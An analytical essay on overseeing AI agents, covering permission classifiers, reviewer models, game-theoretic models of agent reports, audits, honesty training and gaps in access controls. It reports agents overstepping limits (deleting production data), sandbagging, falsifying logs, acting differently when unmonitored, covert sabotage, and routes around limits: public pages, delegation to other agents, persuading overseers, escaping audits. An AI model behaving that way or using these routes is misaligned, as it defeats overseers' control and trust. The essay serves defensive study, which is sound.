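Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier miss more actions that overstepped. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

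### How often the classifier is wrong

In Anthropic's first evaluation, the classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine cases, too few to settle much. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

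(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is 9/52, *n* is 52 and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from 9% to 30%, so the classifier might miss one such action in eleven or nearly one in three. It also assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample, whereas Anthropic's staff picked them from actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged later.

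The one-word verdict on its own missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it would have stopped 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second look removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but every rewording made the results worse overall.

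Ambiguous requests are much harder. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope or level of risk, and assessed the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because it exempts files inside the project. 36.8% of all the actions never reached the classifier, and when the usual command was unavailable, agents tended to get the same result by editing a file. This gap in the fixed rule violates Anderson's requirement that a check must always be invoked. But among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier also missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues chose difficult requests, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

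### What a second model adds, and what it shares with the first

Trębacz and colleagues argue that separating the reviewer from the main agent is valuable in itself. Training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. A model reviewer also doesn't get tired and can handle far more requests than a person. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model. It refused seven, and only three of those refusals ended with a question to the user.

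A reviewing model usually comes from the same developer as the agent, so the two probably have similar training data and methods. OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent, and Anthropic uses one Claude model to check another. If their shared training has taught both models to treat a vague clean-up request as permission to delete, the reviewer is unlikely to stop a deletion the user didn't want.

The reviewer may also rely on the agent's version of events. In contrast to Anthropic's design, OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives the reviewer the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, and it can run read-only checks of its own, though it rarely does. The agent's account can also sway it. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and AI systems hired to attack the reviewer found ways to mislead it into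 approving commands. ​

Using a second model from another company would not fix a lack of evidence. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks for something harmless, but the project's own tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. For instance, a command to clear out old build files can also delete the source code if the project is configured that way, and the command looks the same in both cases. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of these tasks.

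The researchers then kept both models but changed the evidence given to the approver. Their system, Caper, first ran each command in a sandbox, recorded which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, and gave the approver a short report. If the approver blocked the command, Caper restored the sandbox to its earlier state. The rate of harm fell to 6.9%.

A stricter approver would not have achieved the same result. Wu, Chen and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and command but used a harmless tool. In their own test program, the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it was given only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when it was also given the report.

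The researchers designed these tasks to show the problem Caper solves. On a broader set of tasks that other researchers wrote, Caper reduced harm in Claude Code less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither set included an attacker who adapts to the system, for instance with a program that detects the sandbox and behaves well until it is outside. Caper also can't undo an effect that leaves the sandbox, so it has to block network access during the trial run.

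A strategic agent is even harder to stop through review. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on their reviewer to catch a scheming model, because the model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

### Making a gate depend less on the agent

To stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, an approval requirement would have to cover every way the agent could delete data, so that it applies whichever one the agent chooses.

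The approver would also need evidence from Railway's own records, such as the volume's environment, its size and when a program last wrote to it. A record identifying it as the live production volume would have contradicted the agent's guess that only staging was at risk. Anthropic added similar evidence to auto mode after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked its classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier is now given the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether the destination is public or private before an upload of code. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

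Approval requests also have to be rare enough for somebody to read them. OpenAI advises companies to widen the sandbox a little for safe routine work if too many ordinary actions need review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's customers, describes some companies that sort actions by how much damage they could do. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid the most dangerous deletions and leave the rest to the classifier. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every command himself when he works on production systems. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

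A company can require a second approver for actions that can't be undone. The 1,053-tester study suggests this adds little if both approvers read the same text. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed (about 5%), compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. The dangerous commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot too.

A second approver helps more if they know something the first doesn't. The owner of a database, for instance, may know that customers still use it, although a capable agent might try to persuade them to approve its deletion. In the broken vase example, the manager could open the customer's email and look at the photo herself. Each approval should cover one exact action. When a Codex user overrides a refusal, for example, the agent may retry that action once, and the reviewer checks it again.

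## What are an agent's own reports worth once it is strategic?

People who approve an agent's actions or accept its finished work usually rely on something the agent wrote. If the agent is merely careless, they can measure how often its reports are wrong and allow for the errors. A strategic agent chooses what to write with the reader's reaction in mind, so its past error rate may not predict whether its next report is accurate.

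### How much a claim of success proves

Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks. It claims success on every task it completes and, because it is careless, on 30% of those it fails. Out of 1,000 tasks, it claims success on 800 that succeeded and 60 that failed, and it admits the other 140 failures. Since 60 of its 860 claims of success are wrong, a claim of success lowers the estimated chance of failure from 20% to about 7%. An admission is more informative, since every admitted failure is real.

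The strength of an agent's claim of success as evidence depends on how much more often the agent makes it after succeeding than after failing. If an agent fails 20% of the time and is 30% as likely to claim success after a failure as after a success, its claim lowers the chance of failure to about 7%. If it always claims success, the chance stays at 20%. A longer or more detailed report doesn't help if the agent would have written the same one after failing. Current agents are somewhere between these two examples, since in OverclaimBench they falsely claimed a complete review in about half of the cases where the review was incomplete.

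An overseer usually doesn't know which kind of agent wrote the report. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it always claims success and a 90% chance that it is the careless agent. Averaged over both possibilities, the agent falsely claims success after 37% of failures, and a claim of success still cuts the chance of failure to about 8.5%. That figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts every failure equally, and a strategic agent has more reason to lie about some failures than others.

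### One lie in a thousand

An agent that reports truthfully on 999 tasks and lies about one looks 99.9% honest. That average is almost irrelevant if the agent picked the one task because lying there would benefit it most. If $100 is at stake in each of the 999 tasks and $1 million in the other, the honest reports cover only about 9% of the money.

A careless agent's false reports tend to cluster in work that is hard to check, as Greenblatt found. But an overseer who learns where they cluster can look there, and the agent won't respond by moving them elsewhere.

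Spot checks are a weak defence against an agent that lies rarely and chooses when to do it. If one of its 1,000 reports is false, a random check of 50 has a 5% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require checking 950. Tests before deployment may do even worse because they can't safely give the agent a real opportunity to do serious harm, as Carlsmith points out. The agent's good record also gives people a reason to check less.

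Measuring honesty separately on the highest-stakes tasks helps, but there may be too few of them for a useful estimate. A task's price may also have little to do with what the agent stands to gain from it.

### A small conflict of interest

So far we have assumed that the agent is honest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) instead derives honesty from how far two sides' interests differ. It models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to make a decision. Economists call the sender's messages cheap talk when the sender can send any message without penalty and the receiver can't verify it.

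Suppose the agent knows how safe an action is, *θ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overseer thinks every value is equally likely. The agent sends a message, and the overseer then decides how much latitude *a* to grant, also from 0 to 1. The overseer wants *a* to equal *θ*, while the agent wants it to equal *θ* + *b*, so *b* measures their conflict of interest. The overseer's loss is (*a* − *θ*)², and the agent's is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)².

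Precise reports fail even when *b* is only 0.05. If the overseer takes the agent's number at face value, the agent will add 0.05 to it. An overseer who expects this will subtract 0.05, so the agent will add 0.10, and the overseer never reaches a stable way to interpret the numbers.

Coarse ratings can survive, because a small exaggeration may not be enough to justify moving up a whole grade. Suppose the agent chooses between "unsafe", "doubtful" and "safe", each covering a range of *θ*, and the overseer responds to each rating with the middle of its range. If the true value lies exactly on the cut-off between two ratings, the agent has to be indifferent between them, or else it would shift the cut-off. Its preferred latitude must therefore lie halfway between the two latitudes it could get. For a cut-off *θᵢ* with neighbouring cut-offs *θᵢ*₋₁ and *θᵢ*₊₁, this means

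*θᵢ* + *b* = (*θᵢ*₋₁ + 2*θᵢ* + *θᵢ*₊₁)/4,

which rearranges to

(*θᵢ*₊₁ − *θᵢ*) = (*θᵢ* − *θᵢ*₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 here. Three ranges fit if their widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. Four don't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would take up 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long.

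Utgoff's master's thesis, *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game* (2005), derives the rule that *N* different messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Even two messages are therefore impossible when *b* is 0.25 or more. (In her worked example for *b* = 0.1, she gives the cut-off as 0.15, but her formula gives 0.3.)

The table applies the rule to five values of *b*. Its last column shows how much the reports reduce the overseer's average loss compared with having no report.

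| Conflict *b* | Most messages possible | Range covered by the safest rating | Reduction in the overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

A small conflict of interest makes an agent's reports vaguer but still useful, while a large one makes them uninformative. If the agent wants more latitude, its reports are most believable when they argue for less. At *b* = 0.05, for example, "unsafe" narrows an action's rating to between 0 and 0.13, but "safe" could mean any rating above 0.47.

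These are the best cases, because a game of this kind always has another equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*, slides from a course at MIT). In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Crawford and Sobel's original proof that the informative equilibria exist contained mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a valid proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

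The agent is also worse off when nobody can believe it. If an action's true value is 0.95, the best the agent can do is say "safe" and receive a latitude of 0.73, so it would prove the true value if it could.

### What the model assumes

The least realistic assumption for AI agents is that the overseer knows *b*. If the overseer believes *b* is 0.05 and responds to the three ratings accordingly, but it is really 0.3, the agent will never choose "unsafe". It will choose "doubtful" for actions worth less than about 0.22 and "safe" for the rest, so an action worth 0.22 gets a latitude of 0.73. Agents' reports do the most damage when people believe them more than they should. In the model, an overseer who knows that the reports carry no information ignores them.

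The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly how safe the action is. Current agents are overconfident, so their reports would contain mistakes even if *b* were zero. The model covers only a single exchange, but an agent that expects to deal with the same overseer for months may report honestly to build trust, either because it is really cooperating or because it is preparing for one valuable lie.

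The result changes if the overseer can check the message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose Railway's records show whether a volume belongs to staging, and an agent that wants to delete a volume can attach its record to the request. The agent will attach the record if it shows that the volume belongs to staging, so an overseer who receives a request without the record should suspect that the volume doesn't. This inference works only if the overseer knows that the record exists and that the agent could have obtained it.

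The overseer in the model also can't commit to a rule in advance. An overseer who could would do better to set a limit than to ask for a rating. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the overseer lets the agent take any latitude up to 0.95 without asking. The agent usually takes 0.05 too much, but the overseer's average loss is only 0.0023, compared with 0.0159 when they rely on the three ratings. Even at *b* = 0.25, where the agent's reports convey no information, a cap of 0.75 halves the loss. The comparison overstates the cap's advantage because the model treats a small overstep as nearly harmless, whereas a small overstep on a production database can do as much damage as a large one.

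A strategic agent's comparison of two options may be informative even when its rating of each option is not. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one, but doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an agent that wants permission to delete one of two folders, and has no preference between them, might honestly identify the less important one. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight preference between the options will probably determine what the speaker says.

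A second agent can also help the overseer get honest reports. Suppose two agents with the same information report separately, and the overseer refuses both requests if the reports disagree. If one agent is telling the truth, the other gains nothing by lying, so honesty from both is an equilibrium. But if both tell the same lie, the overseer sees no disagreement. Two copies of one model might tell the same lie without communicating, because they reason alike.

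### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. But if a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause, that cause alone lets 1% past both. If the remaining misses, 9% for each safeguard, are independent, they let through about another 0.8%, for a total of about 1.8%.

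Now suppose that the two safeguards are instructions to ask before risky actions and to report problems afterwards. Testers measured the 10% rates on agents that were trying to comply. An agent that isn't trying will neither ask nor report, so both safeguards will miss everything. Nobody could tell this from the 10% figures or the 1% calculated from them.

Even a small chance that the agent is dishonest soon becomes the main problem as cooperative safeguards are added. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent isn't cooperating when a dangerous action comes up, and that when it is cooperating, two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently. About 2% of dangerous actions then get past both. A third cooperative safeguard with the same miss rate would reduce this to 1.1%, but adding more could never bring it below 1%. If the third safeguard were instead an external limit that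 misses 10% of dangerous actions whatever the agent intends, it would reduce the original 2% to 0.2%. This calculation overstates the limit's benefit, because a strategic agent would look for the actions the limit misses.

Safeguards that depend on an agent's cooperation might fail together because they all depend on the agent's belief about who is watching. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes models that reason about how they will be graded or monitored, even when the task doesn't raise the subject. In one test, a model told not to use code for its calculations considered using it secretly, reasoned that a monitor would see the code run, and decided to obey. If a model obeys for that reason, a belief that nobody is monitoring it could stop it from asking permission, flagging doubts and reporting truthfully, all at once.

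Such reasoning seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's recent Codex conversations, and the model did not show awareness of its real surroundings in any of the confirmed cases from Codex or ChatGPT. These counts include only reasoning the model wrote down.

### Can random audits and penalties keep reports honest?

People have conflicts of interest too, yet most taxpayers file roughly accurate returns, partly because the tax office audits some of them and fines cheats. An overseer could likewise check a random sample of an agent's reports and penalise the false ones. This is probably the best reply to the cheap-talk argument, because the agent would then risk a penalty for lying.

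Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, laid the groundwork for this reasoning in economics. He did not take obedience to the law for granted, and noted that societies spend resources on preventing offences and catching offenders. To a first approximation, a $1,000 fine with a 1 in 10 chance of conviction deters as much as a certain $100 fine. An agent that weighs costs and benefits in this way will report honestly if

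*qF* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance that an audit exposes the lie, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from lying. If audits expose 5% of lies, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain.

Auditing rarely with severe penalties usually takes less work than auditing often, but auditors make mistakes. If an honest agent risks a huge penalty whenever an auditor misreads its work, it may learn to avoid difficult tasks or fill its reports with qualifications.

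The overseer can instead choose which reports to audit. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models people whose income others can see only by paying to verify it. The model offers one explanation of why lenders use simple debt contracts. A lender who is repaid in full has no need to inspect the borrower's books, but a borrower could gain by falsely claiming to be unable to pay, so the lender inspects when a borrower makes that claim. An agent gains by claiming success or safety, so an overseer should audit those claims and accept admissions of failure without a check. In the opening example, this would save only 14% of the checks, because the careless agent claims success on 860 of its 1,000 tasks.

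Random audits at a fixed rate are also vulnerable to an agent that chooses when to lie. The condition has to hold for the most valuable lie the agent could tell, because that is the one it will choose. The overseer should therefore audit every high-stakes report. If the audit finishes before the action takes effect, it can prevent the harm, and the penalty hardly matters.

An audit that comes later deters lying only if the agent cares about the penalty. An employer can dock an employee's pay or call the police. A company can shut an agent down, retrain it or replace it, but an agent whose aims end with the current task loses nothing if it is shut down once the task is done. An agent that is easily satisfied, however, may gain so little from lying that even a mild penalty deters it.

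Penalties also have a ceiling. If shutdown is the worst outcome the overseer can impose, and the agent counts it as a loss of 100, a 5% chance of exposure deters only lies worth less than 5 to the agent. To deter lies worth more than that, the overseer can't use Becker's option of raising the penalty and can only audit more often.

Deterrence is weakest if a successful lie would put the agent beyond punishment, for example by allowing it to disable the audits or copy itself to a computer that the overseer can't reach. Suppose a lie has a chance *s* of achieving this and gains the agent nothing otherwise, while the overseer can still audit and punish the failed attempts. The condition becomes

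(1 − *s*)*qF* > *sG*.

With *q* at 5%, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain if *s* is 50%, and more than 180 times if *s* is 90%. If the agent is certain to get away, no penalty is large enough.

Finally, the agent must not be able to tell when an audit is coming. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that could tell. They trained Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, to maximize its total help to people over time and to value its own continued operation as a means to that. They also taught it how oversight works, but showed it no examples of behaving differently when watched.

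In one of the three test settings, the model worked as a sales agent for a product with a free plan and a paid plan. Its sales playbook included instructions to push the paid plan whatever the customer needed, and a warning that reviewers might check sessions and that a violation could halt the deployment. A file on the system showed whether anyone was monitoring, so the agent could know in advance whether it faced an audit with a penalty. At first, the model followed the playbook in 9.9% of monitored sessions and never in unmonitored ones.

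The researchers then used reinforcement learning, scoring the model on the quality of its work and on whether it followed the company's rule. Every scored session was monitored, so a model that complied only when watched would get the same reward as one that always complied. Across the three settings, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. After this training, in 92% to 100% of the cases where the model complied under monitoring, it treated compliance in its written reasoning as a way to deal with oversight.

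Mitrani Hadida and colleagues do not show that ordinary training produces schemers. A control model without the implanted aims showed no such pattern in two of the settings. It showed some in the third, but because it was following the policy, not because it was reasoning about oversight. The researchers also worded the requests to favour the reasoning they wanted to study. The effect reproduced fully on one other model, partly on a second and not at all on the Nemotron models, and it did not carry over to an independent test of self-preservation. The disobedience was also mild, since the unwatched model gave customers better advice than the playbook did.

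Still, the experiment shows how rewards that depend only on watched behaviour can strengthen a tendency to behave differently when unwatched. An overseer can remove this particular signal by waiting until the agent has submitted its reports, then choosing which ones to audit with a random draw the agent can't see. The agent then knows at most how often audits happen.

### Can training make honesty robust?

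Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did not reward honesty directly, but a developer could train for it. In the cheap-talk model, that would mean reducing *b* or making the agent averse to lying itself. If training reduced *b* from 0.25 to 0.05, previously worthless reports would remove 81% of the overseer's loss.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried this on two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes the method in a talk about the results, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The researchers wrote a short set of principles, such as not lying or acting covertly. They had the models work through tasks with the principles in view, and kept the runs in which a model behaved well and cited the principles as its reason. They then trained the models on those runs with the principles removed from the input, so the models had to recall them. After that, they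 used reinforcement learning that scored only the models' actions, not their reasoning.

The training tasks were narrow. In most, the model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to decline and tell somebody. Others looked almost the same but had an honest solution, so that the models would not learn to refuse everything. The researchers tested the models in 26 settings, which included sabotage, deliberate underperformance and false statements. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

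A roughly thirtyfold reduction is impressive in settings so different from the training tasks. People read the reasoning in every flagged run and counted only the unambiguous cases. Looser criteria would have about doubled the rates both before and after training, so they wouldn't have changed the relative improvement much. In a few of the remaining failures, a model cited the principle against lying and then lied, and in some others it invented a principle that it should lie.

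The researchers also tested whether the honesty training could remove an aim the model already had. They trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5 in invented scenarios, then gave it the honesty training. Afterward it attempted sabotage much less often, and its attempts were usually open. Sometimes it emailed people to tell them. Testers could still find situations in which it acted secretly. In a separate test of whether the effect would last, the researchers gave an honesty-trained model further training in coding, using more than 100 times the computing power of the honesty training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of nearly 9%.

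A residual rate of 0.4%, or four runs in a thousand, would be excellent for a reckless agent whose lapses are scattered. But an agent that lies in one chosen case per thousand could produce a rate that low without any training, so the figure can't rule out such an agent.

The models may also have behaved better because they recognised a test. The proportion of runs in which o3 wrote that somebody was testing its honesty or alignment roughly doubled, to about 5%. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. When they removed the suspicion of a test and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted a suspicion, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. (The published transcript describes the first change as a rise in awareness, but only a rise in covert actions makes sense there.)

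Stated suspicion can't explain most of the improvement. Even if a quarter of the suspicious runs would otherwise have involved covert actions, o3's rate would still have been under 2%. Suspicion that the models didn't write down is harder to rule out. Hobbhahn calls the experiment "easy mode", because nobody had trained the models to resist and they were not yet very alert to tests. When Apollo later tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model stated that it was being tested in 54% of cases, on the strictest count, and Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the numbers.

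He also warns that training against lying could backfire. If a badly designed task still rewards cheating most, penalising the cheating a grader catches will, under enough pressure, teach the model to cheat in ways the grader misses. Audits have the same problem, but training changes the model's behaviour directly, whether or not the model cares about penalties.

OpenAI's study of metagaming shows how hard it is to interpret an apparent success. It compared an early version of o3, from before its safety and alignment training, with the released version, which had gone through OpenAI's ordinary training but not the extra honesty training.

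| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | Not given |
| Underperforming to avoid a consequence | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

In the log test, falsification almost disappeared, and so did the reasoning about oversight. But OpenAI says it can't yet distinguish a model that has learned to act well for good reasons from one that has learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Training the model to stop writing such thoughts would make the difference even harder to detect.

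Some of the same researchers are now trying to measure the motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses extra training to give a model contrasting beliefs, so as to measure how far it is pursuing reward. The paper illustrates the problem with a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. While the coin stayed there, the agent scored the same as if it had learned to look for the coin.

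## Which external limits still hold against a strategic agent?

Most external limits have gaps, and an agent's intentions make a big difference to whether it finds them. How well these limits hold therefore depends partly on the agent's motives, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

### Failure by chance and failure by design

Ross Anderson and Roger Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) contrasts Murphy's computer, which fails at random, with Satan's computer, which an opponent controls and causes to fail "at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of coded messages that computers use to prove identities and authorise payments, often over a network that an attacker can tamper with. (Ross Anderson is not the Anderson who reported to the US Air Force in 1972.) Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by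 Ross Anderson*, adds that the opponent keeps trying, "again and again".

Suppose that a limit has a gap, so that one in every million actions open to an agent gets through and does serious harm. A careless agent that takes 10,000 actions more or less at random will hit the gap with a probability of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. An agent that is looking for the gap is held back only by its skill and the time it has. If each attempt lets it rule out half of the remaining possibilities, it will need about 20 attempts, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Real searches are rarely that efficient, but they don't have to be.

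If two limits each let through one action in a million and their gaps are unrelated, only one action in a trillion gets past both, so a careless agent will almost never take one. An agent that searches for the gaps needs about 40 attempts, instead of 20 for a single limit, provided it can learn about each limit separately. Stopping the agent and alerting somebody after a few refusals may help more than adding the second limit, because it takes away most of those attempts.

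A limit's record with careless agents is therefore a poor measure of its strength against strategic ones. Suppose careless agents take three million actions and the limit never fails. A tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million such actions is unsafe, but a strategic agent needs to find only one unsafe action to get past the limit.

Let *O* be the set of things that people have seen agents do, *E* everything the controls would let them do, and *P* everything the owner meant to permit. A clean record shows that *O* lies inside *P*. A strategic agent can pick anything in *E*, so what the owner needs is

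*E* ⊆ *P*.

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give a more detailed version of this condition. They want researchers to examine "the unauthorized effects that remain enabled" as well as how agents behaved in a test.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found that all but one of them assume the agent and its provider are benign. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, do treat the agent as untrusted and possibly malicious. Their software checks each request against permissions for particular resources, such as reading a calendar for June. In their demonstration, they triggered forbidden requests themselves, such as asking for July, and the software blocked them. This confirms that the check works as designed, but nobody tried to find gaps in it.

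Sharma and Grossman also point out that their software cannot distinguish accidental from malicious overreach, so it handles both in the same way. This is a strength for any single request, but a strategic agent will think of requests that an agent overreaching by accident would not.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a July 2026 statement by Anthropic describe agents that got past boundaries their operators had thought closed during tests that year. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Both companies were running cybersecurity tests, where the task is to find weaknesses, so these results are a better guide to how well limits hold against an agent looking for ways past them than a long record of office work would be.

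An external limit holds against a strategic agent only if it meets four conditions. Its enforcement must have no flaw that the agent can exploit, and every route to the harm must pass through that enforcement. The agent must be unable to change the limit or persuade anyone else to change it. The agent must also be unable to cause the harm through actions the limit permits.

### Flaws in the enforcement

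It is very hard to be sure that even a tiny security mechanism has no flaw. Anderson and Needham discuss two protocols that are only three messages long. Researchers took 12 years to notice a serious error in one and 17 years to notice an error in the other, which Needham had helped to design. The 1972 Air Force panel wanted mechanisms small enough for people to analyse completely. These protocols were small enough, and experts had studied them, so small size makes a complete analysis possible but doesn't guarantee that it will be correct.

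Mathematical checking helps find errors in protocols. Anderson and Needham report that one simple logic exposed many errors, and that more elaborate successors did less well. In their experience, most of the effort went into writing the protocol down formally, and any error was usually obvious after that. They suspect that much of the benefit came from having to think clearly about the protocol's assumptions.

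Sometimes a check works as designed but protects the wrong thing. Anderson and Needham describe an electricity meter that customers topped up with tokens from a shop. The designers had protected the amount of money recorded on a token but not the price per unit, so somebody could make a token that charged a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour and kept the meter running almost forever. A shop's refund limit would have the same fault if it capped the refund but not the goodwill credit that an agent can add to the same request. A strategic agent could add an excessive credit every time, while a careless one might do so only occasionally.

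The check also needs accurate information about what each request will do. In Sharma and Grossman's system, someone has to specify which permission each command or part of a web page requires. A mistake can let the agent do something unauthorised, and a correct entry can become wrong when the application changes. Sharma and Grossman consider this the most significant practical limitation of their system. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. Its name and inputs stay the same, so a check of only those will keep approving it.

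A flaw matters only if the agent can find and use it, and AI systems are getting much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. The model was working for people who wanted to fix them, so the same skill helps defenders, though Anthropic says that patching vulnerabilities now takes longer than finding them. Human researchers took 17 years to find an error in three messages, but similar flaws may not stay hidden that long now. A limit that was strong enough last year may therefore be too weak this year, even if nobody has changed it.

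But most attackers have never needed great skill. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a survey of failures in retail banking, Ross Anderson found that most frauds resulted from implementation errors and management failures, and few from technical attacks on the cryptography. If limits on agents fail for similar reasons, much of the protection against a strategic agent comes from ordinary care that a company should already be taking because of reckless agents.

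### Routes around the limit

Suppose a company blocks its agent from emailing customer records to outsiders but lets it edit the public help pages. A careless agent has no reason to put customer records on a help page, so the company might not notice the gap for years. A strategic agent that wanted to release the records could post them there as soon as it noticed that the pages are public. Railway's 48-hour delay had a similar gap, since it covered the dashboard but not the endpoint that the PocketOS agent used.

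A restriction can also be lost between two components that both work properly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service receives the credential but not the policy, so it will deliver anything to anyone. Testing each component separately would find no fault, because the credential is genuine and the service checks it correctly. Watching a well-behaved agent wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would send the summary to Alice. The recipient and content have to be checked by the mail service or by something else before the request reaches it.

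An agent can also get around a limit through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may have no access to sensitive data but still have the authority to approve someone else's access. For example, an agent that handles account requests for a company's IT department may be unable to open the payroll system but able to create an account that can. A reviewer who checked its permissions one at a time might find each of them harmless. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents, each also limited to one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items.

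The owner has to think of every route, while the agent needs to find only one. Denial by default reduces this disadvantage because the owner no longer has to foresee each route. It would have blocked the route through the help page if editing public pages was not part of the job, but not the one through the mail credential, because the job required sending mail.

### Limits that the agent can change

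In the early 1990s, satellite broadcasters controlled access to their channels with a decoder and a smart card in each customer's home. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a signal to disable the card. Anderson and Needham describe how people replaced a part of the decoder with one that blocked the signal. The broadcaster had put its access control inside a device that belonged to the person it wanted to restrict. An agent that administers the computer where its own permission check runs is in a similar position to those customers.

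Moving the check to another machine solves only part of the problem, because somebody can still change the limit. In Sharma and Grossman's system, an agent can't alter its own permissions unless the user allows it to, so the limit holds only if the user can't be persuaded to loosen it. Suppose a shop's agent writes to its manager that the $200 cap on refunds is delaying customers with expensive orders, and attaches ten genuine complaints. The manager raises the cap to $2,000. Everything the agent wrote may be true, but it chose which complaints to send and when. Raising the cap affects every later refund rather than just one, so changes to a limit deserve much closer attention than ordinary approval requests, which people often stop reading carefully.

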